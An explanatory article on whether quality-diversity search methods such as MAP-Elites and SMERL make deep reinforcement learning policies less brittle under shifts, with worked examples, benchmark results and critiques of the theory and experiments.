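# Does quality-diversity search make deep reinforcement learning less brittle?

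## What are brittle policies, and what is quality-diversity search?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The method has produced walking robots and programs that outscore people at Atari games, but the learned behaviour often works only under conditions close to those of training. A change in friction, a damaged leg or a moved object can be enough to make it fail. Quality-diversity search, a family of algorithms from evolutionary computation, is one possible remedy. It produces a collection of good solutions that behave differently from one another, in the hope that some of them still work when conditions change.

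### Policies, returns and shifts

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

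R_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In many problems the agent cannot see the full state. A self-driving car, for example, has cameras but no live map of the whole city. The model of such a problem needs two more parts, a set of possible observations and an observation function that determines which one the policy receives.

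Expected return is an average over episodes in the training environment only. Two policies can have the same expected return but perform very differently under other conditions, and training does not favor either one.

A shift is any difference between training and test conditions. Shifts differ in which part of the model they change. A change of body, such as a broken leg, and a change of dynamics, such as lower friction, both alter the transition function, so the same motor command has a different effect. A change of goal alters the reward function. A change of layout puts walls, objects or opponents in new places. A change of observation, such as when somebody knocks the camera, alters only what the policy receives.

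A policy is brittle if it loses much of its return when conditions shift but the task remains solvable. With J for expected return, the policy π is brittle when J_test(π) is far below J_train(π) although some other policy π′ still achieves a high J_test(π′). The task must remain solvable because some losses are unavoidable. A robot with a broken leg may be unable to reach its old speed under any policy, and that part of the loss isn't evidence that its policy was brittle. The cleanest measure is regret, the gap in return between a policy and the best possible policy for the new conditions, which Samvelyan uses to judge how hard a test case is for an agent. Researchers seldom know the best possible policy, so they usually look for a sign that is easier to obtain that the task is still feasible.

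Test results also depend on how much experience the agent gets in the new conditions before it is scored. Zero-shot generalisation means performance with no trials or training in those conditions, while few-shot adaptation allows a small, stated number of trials.

### Two recent measurements

*Understanding the Synergies between Quality-Diversity and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2023) lists the brittleness of learned policies among the open problems of deep reinforcement learning. The problem persists in later and larger models.

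Agents trained by reinforcement learning can do worse at a game when it is made easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a tool that changes an Atari game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Pong, the "lazy enemy" variation freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The researchers trained agents for 200 million frames on the original games, then tested them without further training on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every algorithm's aggregate score fell. Agents trained with IMPALA, a method that gathers experience on many machines at once, held up better than the other agents that learn from raw pixels, and their average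 on the variations was still above human level. But even these agents lost more than half of their advantage over random play on 10 of the 15 games the researchers examined more closely.

To check that the variations were not simply harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, dipped slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. The agents' failures count as brittleness only if the tasks stayed solvable, and nearly all of them did. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The researchers picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so "10 of 15" doesn't estimate how often a random modification breaks an agent. The people could also learn while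 playing the variation, whereas the networks stayed fixed, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

Pong also shows how a policy can become brittle. In the original game the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle, and they return the ball well until the opponent stops moving, when they start to miss. Following the ball and following the opponent earn the same return in training, and the agents happened to learn the rule that fails when the opponent's behavior changes. Earlier benchmarks, CoinRun in 2019 and Procgen in 2020, used programs to generate a wide variety of levels, but later work found that even this variety did not keep agents from learning the wrong rule.

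Current robot control systems show a similar pattern. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) tests what happens when something changes while a simulated robot arm is already at work. Each of its 8,000 cases is a pair of runs. In one run, nothing unusual happens. In the other, the simulator replays the same actions until the gripper nears its target, then introduces one event and lets the policy continue. Because the task, starting state, random seed and earlier actions all match, the difference in success between the two runs measures the event's effect.

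There are eight types of event, with 1,000 pairs each: the target object moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, the camera image becomes noisy, the lighting changes, the colours of the scene change, irrelevant objects appear, or an obstacle appears near the target. These are all shifts of layout or observation, and none changes the robot's body or the laws of its motion.

All fourteen policies did worse after the event, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows five of them, and its last three columns give the percentage-point change in success for each type of event separately.

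| Policy | Success without event (%) | Success with event (%) | Camera shift | Image noise | Target moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3 | 66.9 | −17.9 | −20.6 | −32.0 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | +0.9 | −27.5 | −43.7 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1 | 39.4 | −31.5 | −67.9 | −34.7 |
| X-VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | −55.9 | −30.0 | −52.3 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | −14.7 | −18.5 | −23.9 |

A small average drop in success can make a weak policy look robust. SmolVLA has the smallest overall drop of the fourteen policies, 11.0 points, but it completed few runs even without the event. The event broke 56.1% of the runs it would otherwise have completed, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2. Policies can also fail when nothing changes mid-task. When Zhang and colleagues moved the camera before the first action, X-VLA succeeded in 1.3% of cases, compared with 68.2% from the usual viewpoint.

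LIBERO-MAX provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. The fourteen policies are described as pretrained on robot, video or web data and then adapted to the LIBERO tasks, in several cases using recorded demonstrations. None of the descriptions mentions reinforcement learning. LIBERO-MAX therefore shows that brittleness is a current problem for learned robot policies in general. Also, nobody has shown that every altered task can be completed. Automatic checks confirmed that objects were visible, reachable and free of collisions, but a human audit was unfinished at publication.

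Policies can have different weak spots. For example, a camera shift that ruins X-VLA's performance barely affects HiMem-WAM's. But the same events mostly hurt all fourteen policies, and the rank correlation between their profiles of losses averaged 0.80. Nobody had selected these policies to differ from one another. Keeping several good policies in reserve evidently gives little protection by itself, and quality-diversity search aims to create differences between policies deliberately.

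### How MAP-Elites works

Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define the goal of quality-diversity search as a collection that is as diverse as possible in behaviour and in which each member performs as well as possible. Formally, the search divides the space of behaviours into niches N₁ to N_t that together cover it, and maximises quality within each. All niches count equally, even those where the best solution is mediocre, unlike in methods that look for the few highest peaks in quality.

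For policies, quality is expected return. Behaviour needs a descriptor, a short list of numbers that somebody chooses in advance and computes from what the policy did during an episode. A common choice for walking robots, used in the benchmark suite of Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, is the share of time each foot touches the ground:

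b_i = (1/T) Σ_t C_i(t),

where T is the number of time steps and C_i(t) is 1 if foot i is on the ground at step t and 0 otherwise. A four-legged robot then has a descriptor of four numbers, which together give a rough picture of how much each leg contributes to the gait.

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. It cuts each dimension of the descriptor into intervals, so that descriptor space becomes a grid of cells, and stores at most one policy per cell. The stored collection is the archive. After a first batch of random policies has gone into the grid, the algorithm repeats five steps until the computing budget runs out:

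1. Select a filled cell at random, each with equal probability, and copy its policy.
2. Mutate the copy, for instance by adding small random numbers to the network's weights.
3. Evaluate the mutated policy by running it in the environment and recording its return.
4. Compute its descriptor from the same run, and find the cell to which that descriptor belongs.
5. If the cell is empty, store the new policy there. If the cell has an occupant, replace it only if the new policy has the higher return. Otherwise discard the new policy.

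A new policy competes only with the occupant of its own cell, and that cell need not be the one its parent came from.

An invented example with a two-legged robot shows how the archive keeps track of policies. The archive sorts them by whether each foot touches the ground at least half the time, which gives four cells: "both", "left" (only the left foot does), "right" (only the right foot does) and "neither" (a bouncing gait). The archive starts with three random policies, and three rounds of the loop follow.

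| Round | Parent's cell | Contact time (left, right) | Return | Cell | Outcome | Filled cells | Sum of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.7, 0.8 | 40 | both | stored | 1 | 40 |
| Start | none | 0.6, 0.3 | 25 | left | stored | 2 | 65 |
| Start | none | 0.9, 0.6 | 30 | both | discarded, 30 < 40 | 2 | 65 |
| 1 | left | 0.4, 0.3 | 10 | neither | stored | 3 | 75 |
| 2 | both | 0.8, 0.4 | 55 | left | replaces the 25 | 3 | 105 |
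| 3 | neither | 0.2, 0.4 | 8 | neither | discarded, 8 < 10 | 3 | 105 |

In round 1, the archive accepts a policy worse than any found so far because its cell is empty. An ordinary optimiser would have discarded it. In round 2, mutating the shuffling gait produces an excellent left-leaning gait, so a parent from one cell improves another.

The two usual summary figures can be calculated from the last row. Coverage is the number of filled cells, which is 3 (or 75% of the grid). The QD score is the sum of the returns in the archive, which is 10 + 55 + 40 = 105. Flageat and colleagues first rescale each return to lie between 0 and 1, so if possible returns run from 0 to 100, the score becomes 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.40 = 1.05. Rescaling matters when returns can be negative, since otherwise filling an empty cell could lower the score. The QD score rises both when more cells are filled and when the policies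 in them improve, but it doesn't distinguish between the two. An archive with a single policy that returns 105 would have the same unscaled score as this one. Both coverage and the QD score are measured only in the training environment, so neither shows how the policies perform under any shift.

As Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) note, the number of cells in the grid grows exponentially with the number of descriptor dimensions. Five intervals per foot give 625 cells for a four-footed robot and 15,625 for a six-footed one. Thirty intervals per foot would give the six-footed robot 729 million. Random mutation is also inefficient for improving a network with thousands of weights, so newer versions add gradient steps from deep reinforcement learning.

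### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search grew out of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They observed that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop search from reaching it, a problem they call deception. If a robot in a maze is rewarded for its straight-line closeness to the exit, search tends to end in the dead end nearest the exit, because every way out leads through positions with lower reward. Novelty search ignores the objective and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. The score is the average distance in behaviour space between the candidate and its k nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and a record of past behaviours. In a fuller account, *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), novelty search solved a deceptive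 maze in significantly fewer evaluations than search for the objective, and it found two-legged walkers that went further.

Colas, Madhavan and colleagues (2020) note in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* that when the space of behaviours is large, a search for novelty alone can keep producing new outcomes, few of which are useful. Lehman and Stanley faced this problem when they evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, because most new bodies cannot move at all. Adding speed as a second objective helps only partly, because different bodies have different natural speeds and the slower types die out. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), they therefore compared each creature's performance only with that of creatures of similar build. A single run then produced a wider range of working bodies. However, the best creatures were less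 fit than the best ones under global competition, since a population of fixed size that explores many niches has less effort to spend on each.

MAP-Elites keeps the local competition but simplifies the rest by replacing shifting neighbourhoods with fixed cells and using the archive as the population, so a niche stays filled once it has been filled. Pugh and his co-authors introduced the name "quality diversity" for the whole family of methods in 2015, together with the QD score.

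Quality-diversity search may not always lower peak performance. On a small pattern-recognition task for neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites produced a better single best solution than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, probably because the task is deceptive and the conventional algorithm had no pressure towards diversity. They presented the results as preliminary. It seems safest to expect lower peak performance on tasks where following the reward works well, and perhaps higher on deceptive tasks, where it misleads.

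### Three claims about robustness

Nothing so far involves a change of conditions. The claim that having many different good policies makes reinforcement learning less brittle can mean that each stored policy is more robust than a policy from ordinary training, that the collection contains at least one policy that still works even if most of the others fail, or that the collection provides better starting points for further training in the new conditions. Papers often conflate these three claims, though each could be true while the others are false.

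Suppose the two-legged robot's left leg weakens, and the returns of its stored policies fall from 55 to 3 for "left", from 40 to 15 for "both" and from 10 to 6 for "neither". The best policy in the collection now earns 15, while a search that had kept only the policy with the highest original return would be left with 3. Finding the best one by trying each policy once takes three episodes in the damaged state, and any comparison with a single policy should include this selection budget. The most useful policy would probably have been in the "right" cell, which is empty because the search never found one. Further training could start from the policy that earns 15 instead of the one that earns 3, though it may not reach a higher final return.

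The loop described above gives little reason to expect individual policies to be robust, because it ranks them only by return in the training environment. Flageat and colleagues took archives for a simulated four-legged robot that had to move in every direction, ran each stored policy another 50 times in the same simulator, and rebuilt the archives from the averages. Coverage and QD score fell by as much as 80%. They suggest that many policies had earned their places by luck. The algorithm evaluates each candidate once and keeps the winner, so in an environment with random variation it collects policies that had one good run, and these are hard to displace. Random search found few policies, but they were more consistent. This was one task, and part of the loss came from policies whose average behaviour belonged in another cell. Still, many stored policies failed to repeat their recorded results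 under ordinary noise in the training environment, which is a milder test than a shift.

The claim that some member of the archive will still work after a shift has better support. Colas and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which MAP-Elites produced a repertoire of walking gaits that let simulated and physical robots recover quickly from joint damage. The foot-contact descriptor suits this purpose because it separates gaits by how much they use each leg, and a gait that hardly uses a leg is affected less when that leg breaks. But a descriptor can also fail to separate policies that would respond differently to a shift. In Pong, a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent may move their own paddle identically throughout training. Any descriptor of that movement would put both in the same cell, which keeps only one policy, and their returns would give no basis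 for choosing between them. How far the claim holds therefore depends on how the descriptor relates to the shift, a condition that needs a more formal statement.

Better starting points are the least direct of the three benefits. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four stored networks and found that it passed through many distant regions of the map. They also cite an experiment in which a single MAP-Elites run found better solutions for each cell than separate searches for one cell at a time. Mediocre solutions of one kind can evidently lead to good solutions of another. But the task stayed the same throughout. To show that an archive gives a head start after a shift, an experiment would have to continue training in the new conditions from archived policies, from the single best policy and from scratch, with the same number of episodes for each. It would also have to count the episodes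 spent building the archive.

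## Why might a set of different policies survive a change that breaks the best one?

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares a learning agent to a person crossing a forest. If the shortest path closes, a person who also remembers slower paths can still get across. The paper's method, SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), tries to learn alternative solutions as well as the best one, using a single training environment.

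SMERL trains a latent-conditioned policy, which is one network with an extra input z. Each value of z makes the network behave differently, so five values give five policies. SMERL has no archive and no hand-chosen behaviour descriptor.

### The goal and its substitute

Write J_M(π) for the expected return of policy π in environment M, and S for the set of test environments that might occur. The aim is to choose the set of policies Π that achieves

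max over Π of [ min over M′ in S of ( max over π in Π of J_M′(π) ) ].

In each possible test environment, a set's score is the highest return that any of its policies earns there. The set's worst case is its lowest score across these environments, and the formula gives the set with the highest worst case. Suppose three routes to a goal earn 10, 9 and 8, and a barrier may close either the 10-point or the 9-point route, which then earns 0. An agent that keeps only the 10-point route has a worst case of 0. An agent that keeps both the 10-point and 9-point routes has a worst case of 9, because the barrier never closes both at once.

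The formula doesn't limit the size of the set. In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *One Solution is Not All You Need*, one reviewer pointed out that the best set would then contain every policy. In practice, the selection budget limits the size, since each member needs at least one trial.

Nobody can optimise this goal directly when the test environments are unknown. SMERL substitutes a problem that involves only the training environment M:

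maximise I(τ; z), subject to J_M(π_z) ≥ J* − ε for every z.

Here τ is a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode), J* is the best possible return in training, and ε is a tolerance. I(τ; z) is the mutual information between the trajectory and the latent input z, or how much the trajectory reveals about which z produced it. If z has five equally likely values, I(τ; z) is 0 when all five policies behave alike and log 5, about 1.61, when every trajectory is enough to identify its z.

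Whole trajectories are hard to work with, so SMERL uses individual states. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict z from a state that the policy visited. Write q(z|s) for the probability it assigns to the correct z, and p(z) for the probability of drawing that z in the first place. At each step the policy receives

r + α [log q(z|s) − log p(z)] if its return is at least J* − ε, and r alone otherwise,

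where r is the ordinary reward and α sets the weight of the bonus. With five policies, p(z) is 0.2. A state that identifies its policy with certainty earns a bonus of 1.61 (before weighting), a state that all five policies visit equally often earns 0, and a state that points to the wrong policy, with q at 0.05, earns −1.39. A policy that falls below the threshold gets no bonus until its return recovers.

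The information in separate states, averaged over steps, is a lower bound on I(τ; z). Kumar and colleagues describe the sum as a lower bound, but the sum can exceed I(τ; z). If five policies are distinguishable at each of 200 steps, the sum is 200 log 5, although I(τ; z) cannot exceed log 5. When episodes have a fixed length, the same policies maximise the sum and the average, so correcting the bound doesn't change the algorithm.

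The test-time rule is to run each policy for one episode in the new environment and keep the one with the highest return.

The threshold depends on J*, which is usually unknown. Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and use its return as the value. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that SMERL therefore needs some other method to solve the task beforehand.

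### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues define a robustness set of test environments for which the method should work. Let π′ be the best policy in the test environment M′. Then M′ belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

- **Near-optimality:** π′ earns a return within ε of the best possible return in the training environment.
- **Same trajectories:** π′ produces the same distribution of trajectories in M′ as in the training environment.

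Both conditions concern only the policy that is best after the change. It does not matter how badly the old favourite fails.

The three routes show what this includes. Set ε to 2, so that all three count as near-optimal.

| Change | Best policy afterwards | Its return in training | Near-optimal? | Same trajectories? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier on the 10-point route | 9-point route | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
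| Barriers on the 10- and 9-point routes | 8-point route | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Goal moves to another room | a route to that room | 0 | no | yes | no |
| Whole floor becomes slippery | 8-point route with earlier braking | 8 at most | perhaps | no | no |

After one barrier appears, trials of the three policies return 0, 9 and 8, and the agent keeps the 9-point route. If ε were 1 instead of 2, the theory would no longer cover two barriers, because nothing in training would have favored keeping the 8-point route.

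Moving the goal does not change the laws of motion, so a policy follows the same path as before. This change fails the near-optimality condition because a policy that walks to the new room would have earned nothing in training. An exception is a new goal that lies on one of the old routes, provided the agent loses nothing by walking on to the old goal afterwards. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved a related limit in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, which is that skills that maximise mutual information do not include an optimal policy for every possible reward function. But they are the best starting point when an adversary chooses the reward, under a particular assumption about how the agent then adapts. That result supports the claim about better starting points for further training more than the claim that some stored policy will already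 work.

Four propositions link the robustness set to what SMERL optimises. Proposition 1, which follows from the set's definition, is that the best policy for each environment in the set is also near-optimal in the training environment. Proposition 2 is the converse, that every near-optimal deterministic policy is the best one for some environment in the set. For example, that environment could heavily penalise any departure from the policy's route. Having the best policy for each environment in the robustness set therefore requires having every near-optimal policy.

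Proposition 3 uses this to replace the search over unknown environments with a search over policies. The original worst-case goal has the same solution as finding a set that contains, for each near-optimal policy, a member that reproduces its trajectories. The same-trajectory condition lets the agent do this matching in the training environment. By Proposition 4, maximising mutual information under the return constraint finds that set, as long as z has at least as many values as there are near-optimal deterministic policies.

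That last requirement is very hard to meet. An agent that crosses a 5 × 5 grid from corner to corner has 70 equally short routes, and on a 10 × 10 grid it has 48,620. The analysis also assumes finitely many states and actions, and the proof of Proposition 4 uses deterministic dynamics. Kumar and colleagues ran SMERL with five policies on robots whose states and actions are continuous. They note that the theory would need a measure of distance between trajectories for such cases, to determine how much a near miss reduces performance. The propositions explain why diversity could help, but they don't guarantee that it will with five policies on a robot.

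A change in physics that applies everywhere almost always breaks the same-trajectory condition. For π′ to produce the same trajectories in both environments, every action it takes must have the same effect in both, so the change can only affect states that π′ never visits or actions that it never takes. A fallen tree satisfies this, but lower friction, stronger gravity or a heavier body does not, because it alters the outcome of nearly every step. A broken motor satisfies it if the best policy for the damaged robot left that motor idle even before the damage.

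Diversity could still help against global changes. On the slippery floor, a route with wide bends might still earn 6 while a route with sharp corners earns 1. But the propositions give no reason to expect this, so it has to be tested. Kumar and colleagues expect the assumption to hold mainly for local changes, such as a few new obstacles or a patch of altered terrain. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the test environments had been designed to suit the method, and asked how much it gains over training on varied environments if it works only close to the training conditions.

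### The SMERL experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A two-legged "half-cheetah" had to reach a point three units ahead, while a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move forward at a target speed. Training took place in the unaltered simulator. The researchers then introduced three kinds of perturbation, each in a range of strengths:

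- an obstacle in the robot's way, with a height between 0 and 0.6;
- a backward force on one joint during steps 10 to 15, up to 1,900 units for the cheetah and 190 for the other two;
- motor failure, which switched off four of the cheetah's motors, or two of the walker's or hopper's, for up to 100 steps.

SMERL learned five policies, and each had one trial in the altered environment. The researchers then ran the best one five more times to score it. They repeated training with three random seeds. The main comparison is with SAC agents that had either one policy or five, since the five-policy version had the same selection budget as SMERL but no diversity bonus. The other baselines were DIAYN, which learns distinguishable skills without a task reward; a weighted sum of the SAC and DIAYN rewards; and robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains one policy against an adversary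 that pushes the robot.

In all nine combinations of robot and perturbation, SMERL was at least as robust as both versions of SAC. Five-policy SAC beat single-policy SAC in all of them except the cheetah with an obstacle, so some of the benefit came from having several policies to choose from, and the diversity bonus added more. The weighted sum beat SMERL on the walker with motor failure and, to some extent, on the walker with an obstacle. RARL beat single-policy SAC under forces and motor failures but did worse with obstacles, which its adversary could not simulate. Under the largest perturbations, every method failed in most environments.

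The size of the advantage is uncertain. The experiments used only three seeds, and the shaded bands in the plots cover only half a standard deviation on each side of the mean. The researchers also chose ε and α by testing candidate values on the cheetah with an obstacle of height 0.2, one of the perturbations in the final evaluation. They tuned the weighted sum and RARL on the same test, so it did not favour SMERL alone, and they kept the chosen values for all the other tests. Still, SMERL was sensitive to ε, and someone facing an unknown shift would have no such test to tune on. SMERL has had mixed results in later comparisons.

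The joint force and the motor failure also fit the theory poorly. The force pushes the same joint during the same five steps whichever policy is running, so no policy can avoid it. Kumar and colleagues argue that small perturbations leave the best policies' trajectories unchanged, but this can be only approximately true. SMERL's gains against forces came largely outside the robustness set.

One reviewer asked for each policy's results separately, to check that no single policy was best everywhere. The table shows the returns of the five cheetah policies under increasing force, for one seed. Returns are negative because the reward is minus the distance to the goal, so values nearer to zero are better. The last column shows the gain from using the best policy at each force instead of policy 5, which did best in training.

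| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Gain over policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 0 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 0 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 | 201.4 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 | 385.8 |
| 700 | −1046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1758.8 | −913.9 | 144.2 |
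| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 | 44.2 |

At a force of 300, policy 5 is second worst of the five, and policy 4, which was second best in training, is by far the worst. Training return is a poor predictor of which policy will withstand the change. At 900, all five fail and score about the same. Some of the gain in the last column may be luck, since the highest of five noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

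Policy 3 is the best of the five at forces of 500 and 700, but in training it ended 84% further from zero than policy 5, well outside the 10% tolerance that SMERL was supposed to enforce. The threshold only switches the bonus on and off, so a policy can still finish below it. Enforcing the near-optimality condition would have excluded the most useful backup policy in this run. A MAP-Elites archive might have an advantage here because it keeps mediocre policies as long as they occupy their own cells.

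The hopper gives the clearest case of another policy working when the best one fails. Its best policy in training earned 663.9, but only 191.0 under a force of 90. Policy 5 earned 630.8 in training and 635.2 under the same force. The cheetah did not need an alternative policy when it met an obstacle. Policy 5 was best at every height in the results table, up to 0.5, and its return never fell more than 2 points below its training level of −72.3. Because that one policy was robust throughout, the run provides no evidence that having several to choose from helps.

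### Why policies must fail for different reasons

A set of policies protects against a shift only if its members do not all fail together. *AutoQD* (2025), a later quality-diversity method, likewise requires only that a few policies do much better than the rest after a change, even if many do badly. The chance that all of them fail depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose each of five policies fails under half of all shifts. If the failures are independent, all five fail in 0.5⁵ of cases, or about 3%. If the policies are identical, all five fail in 50% of cases, so the four extra policies add no protection.

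Even a little correlation between failures removes much of the protection. For example, five policies might each have a 50% chance of failing under any shift, but one shift in five affects something they all share, so that they all fail or all survive. If their failures under the other shifts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 12.5%, four times as high as with full independence. Adding more policies can't bring it below 10%.

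Failures can also be complementary, which is better than independent. For example, one gait might rely on the left leg and another on the right. If exactly one leg breaks, and either is equally likely to, each gait fails half the time but the two never fail together. These two gaits protect better than five policies that each fail half the time independently.

Training several policies for reward alone often produces near-copies. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) tested this on a simulated walker in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*. They trained ten policies only for reward, tried each in ten episodes under altered conditions, and kept the best. The set did about as well as a single policy, so they concluded that the algorithm had found the same policy repeatedly. In the SMERL experiment, SAC with five policies did somewhat better than a single policy, so reward-only training may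 sometimes produce useful differences by accident.

A bonus for diversity doesn't solve the problem if it rewards irrelevant differences. SMERL's bonus depends on whether the discriminator can distinguish the policies, regardless of how far apart they are. Two gaits that differ only in the angle of one raised arm could earn the full 1.61, and both would fail if the same leg broke. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case from a football game in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*. A measure that compares actions can score two teams as very different when the only difference is what an idle player does far from the ball. They also trained sets of four policies on three football tasks and counted the distinct passing routes in each set. SMERL found 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0 on average, while repeating ordinary training with different random seeds found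 2.7, 1.7 and 2.0.

Robot arms show the same weakness. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) report in *Trajectory First* that DIAYN's discriminator could tell skills apart by how the arm moved through empty space, even though the object on the table moved the same way. When they tested Zahavy and colleagues' method on a button-pressing task, all five policies in a set often pressed the button with the same part of the arm, though that part varied between training runs. If an obstacle kept that part away from the button, the whole set would presumably fail. Exploration is part of the cause, because small random changes to a policy rarely lead from one way of touching an object to another, so the diversity bonus has nothing to reinforce.

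The policies have to differ in whatever the change disrupts. To handle a broken leg, they should differ in which legs they use; for an obstacle, in where they go; and for a frozen opponent in Pong, in which object they follow. Variety in training tasks seems to work similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training a robot policy on eight scenes prepared it better for unseen scenes than training on eight objects did, by 6.6 percentage points, while training on eight objects was better for unseen objects, by 9.4 points. Choosing a descriptor or diversity bonus therefore means guessing what will change, even if training includes no altered environments.

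### When no fixed policy is the right answer

SMERL assumes that some fixed policy will work after a shift, and that the agent only has to find out which one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) question that assumption in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never seen. It can look through every window, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is the better strategy.

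The map contains all the information the robot needs, but after limited training the robot cannot be sure what the map means. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as partial observability. Several environments are consistent with the agent's training experience. In the model, one of them, M, is drawn at random at the start of each test episode, according to how plausible it is given the training data. The full state is (M, s), but the agent sees only s. They call this model the epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part is what the agent has not learned. If the initial assumptions about plausible environments are correct, a policy's expected return in this model equals its expected return at test time.

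The best policy in such a model generally needs memory, because events during the episode give clues about which M is the real one. Ghosh and colleagues show this with an image-labelling game in which the agent keeps guessing until it is right and receives a reward of -1 for each wrong guess. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

- A fixed rule that always picks the likelier label is right at once in nine games out of ten. In the tenth it repeats the same wrong answer for ever.
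- A policy with memory tries the likelier label, then the other one. It makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average.
- The best policy without memory has to choose at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which here means 75% and 25%. It makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average.

When the game used images of clothing, a standard algorithm did learn to repeat its wrong answers. Versions of the agent that guessed randomly after a first mistake, or worked through the labels by elimination, performed equally well in training and better on new images.

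SMERL's test-time rule also works by elimination, but it runs each policy for a whole episode before ruling it out. An agent with memory can rule out a route within an episode. In the three-route example, it might walk up to the barrier, turn back and take the 9-point route, earning perhaps 6 after the detour. If it does this in every episode, it has 18 points after three episodes. SMERL earns 0, 9 and 8 in its three trials, a total of 17, and then 9 in each later episode, so it moves ahead in the fourth. But SMERL is the wrong choice if there is only one attempt, or if walking into the barrier destroys the robot.

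A set of specialists may not contain the best policy for a single attempt. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty can take actions that are suboptimal in every one of the plausible environments. For example, looking through windows is suboptimal in any particular zoo, because it would be quicker to go straight to the otters. They also prove that a policy that is optimal in many, but not all, of the plausible environments can have an arbitrarily low expected return compared with the best policy. Adding randomness everywhere is not enough either, because the agent should act randomly only where it is unsure.

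Unlike SMERL, Ghosh and colleagues' practical algorithm, LEEP, encourages its policies to act alike. It resamples the training levels to make four overlapping sets, trains one policy on each, and penalises each policy for disagreeing with the combination of all four. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member assigns to it, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. They trained LEEP on 200 levels each of four video games from the Procgen benchmark and tested it on the full range of levels, with no trials beforehand. It outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three games and equalled it on the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell below that of the untrained policy during training, and LEEP avoided this. Four policies trained without the penalty for disagreement beat PPO but not LEEP.

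Whether differences between policies are useful depends on how the agent uses the policies at test time. An agent that tries them all and picks one needs them to differ, but an agent that merges them into one policy needs them to be compatible, because the average of a route to the left of a tree and a route to the right runs into the tree. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) studied merging by training several new networks to copy one trained agent and averaging their outputs. Under strict assumptions about symmetry, they proved that a larger ensemble and more varied training data improve a bound on performance in unseen environments, and their experimental results were consistent with this. All the copies imitate the same behaviour, so averaging can cancel their individual errors without mixing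 incompatible plans.

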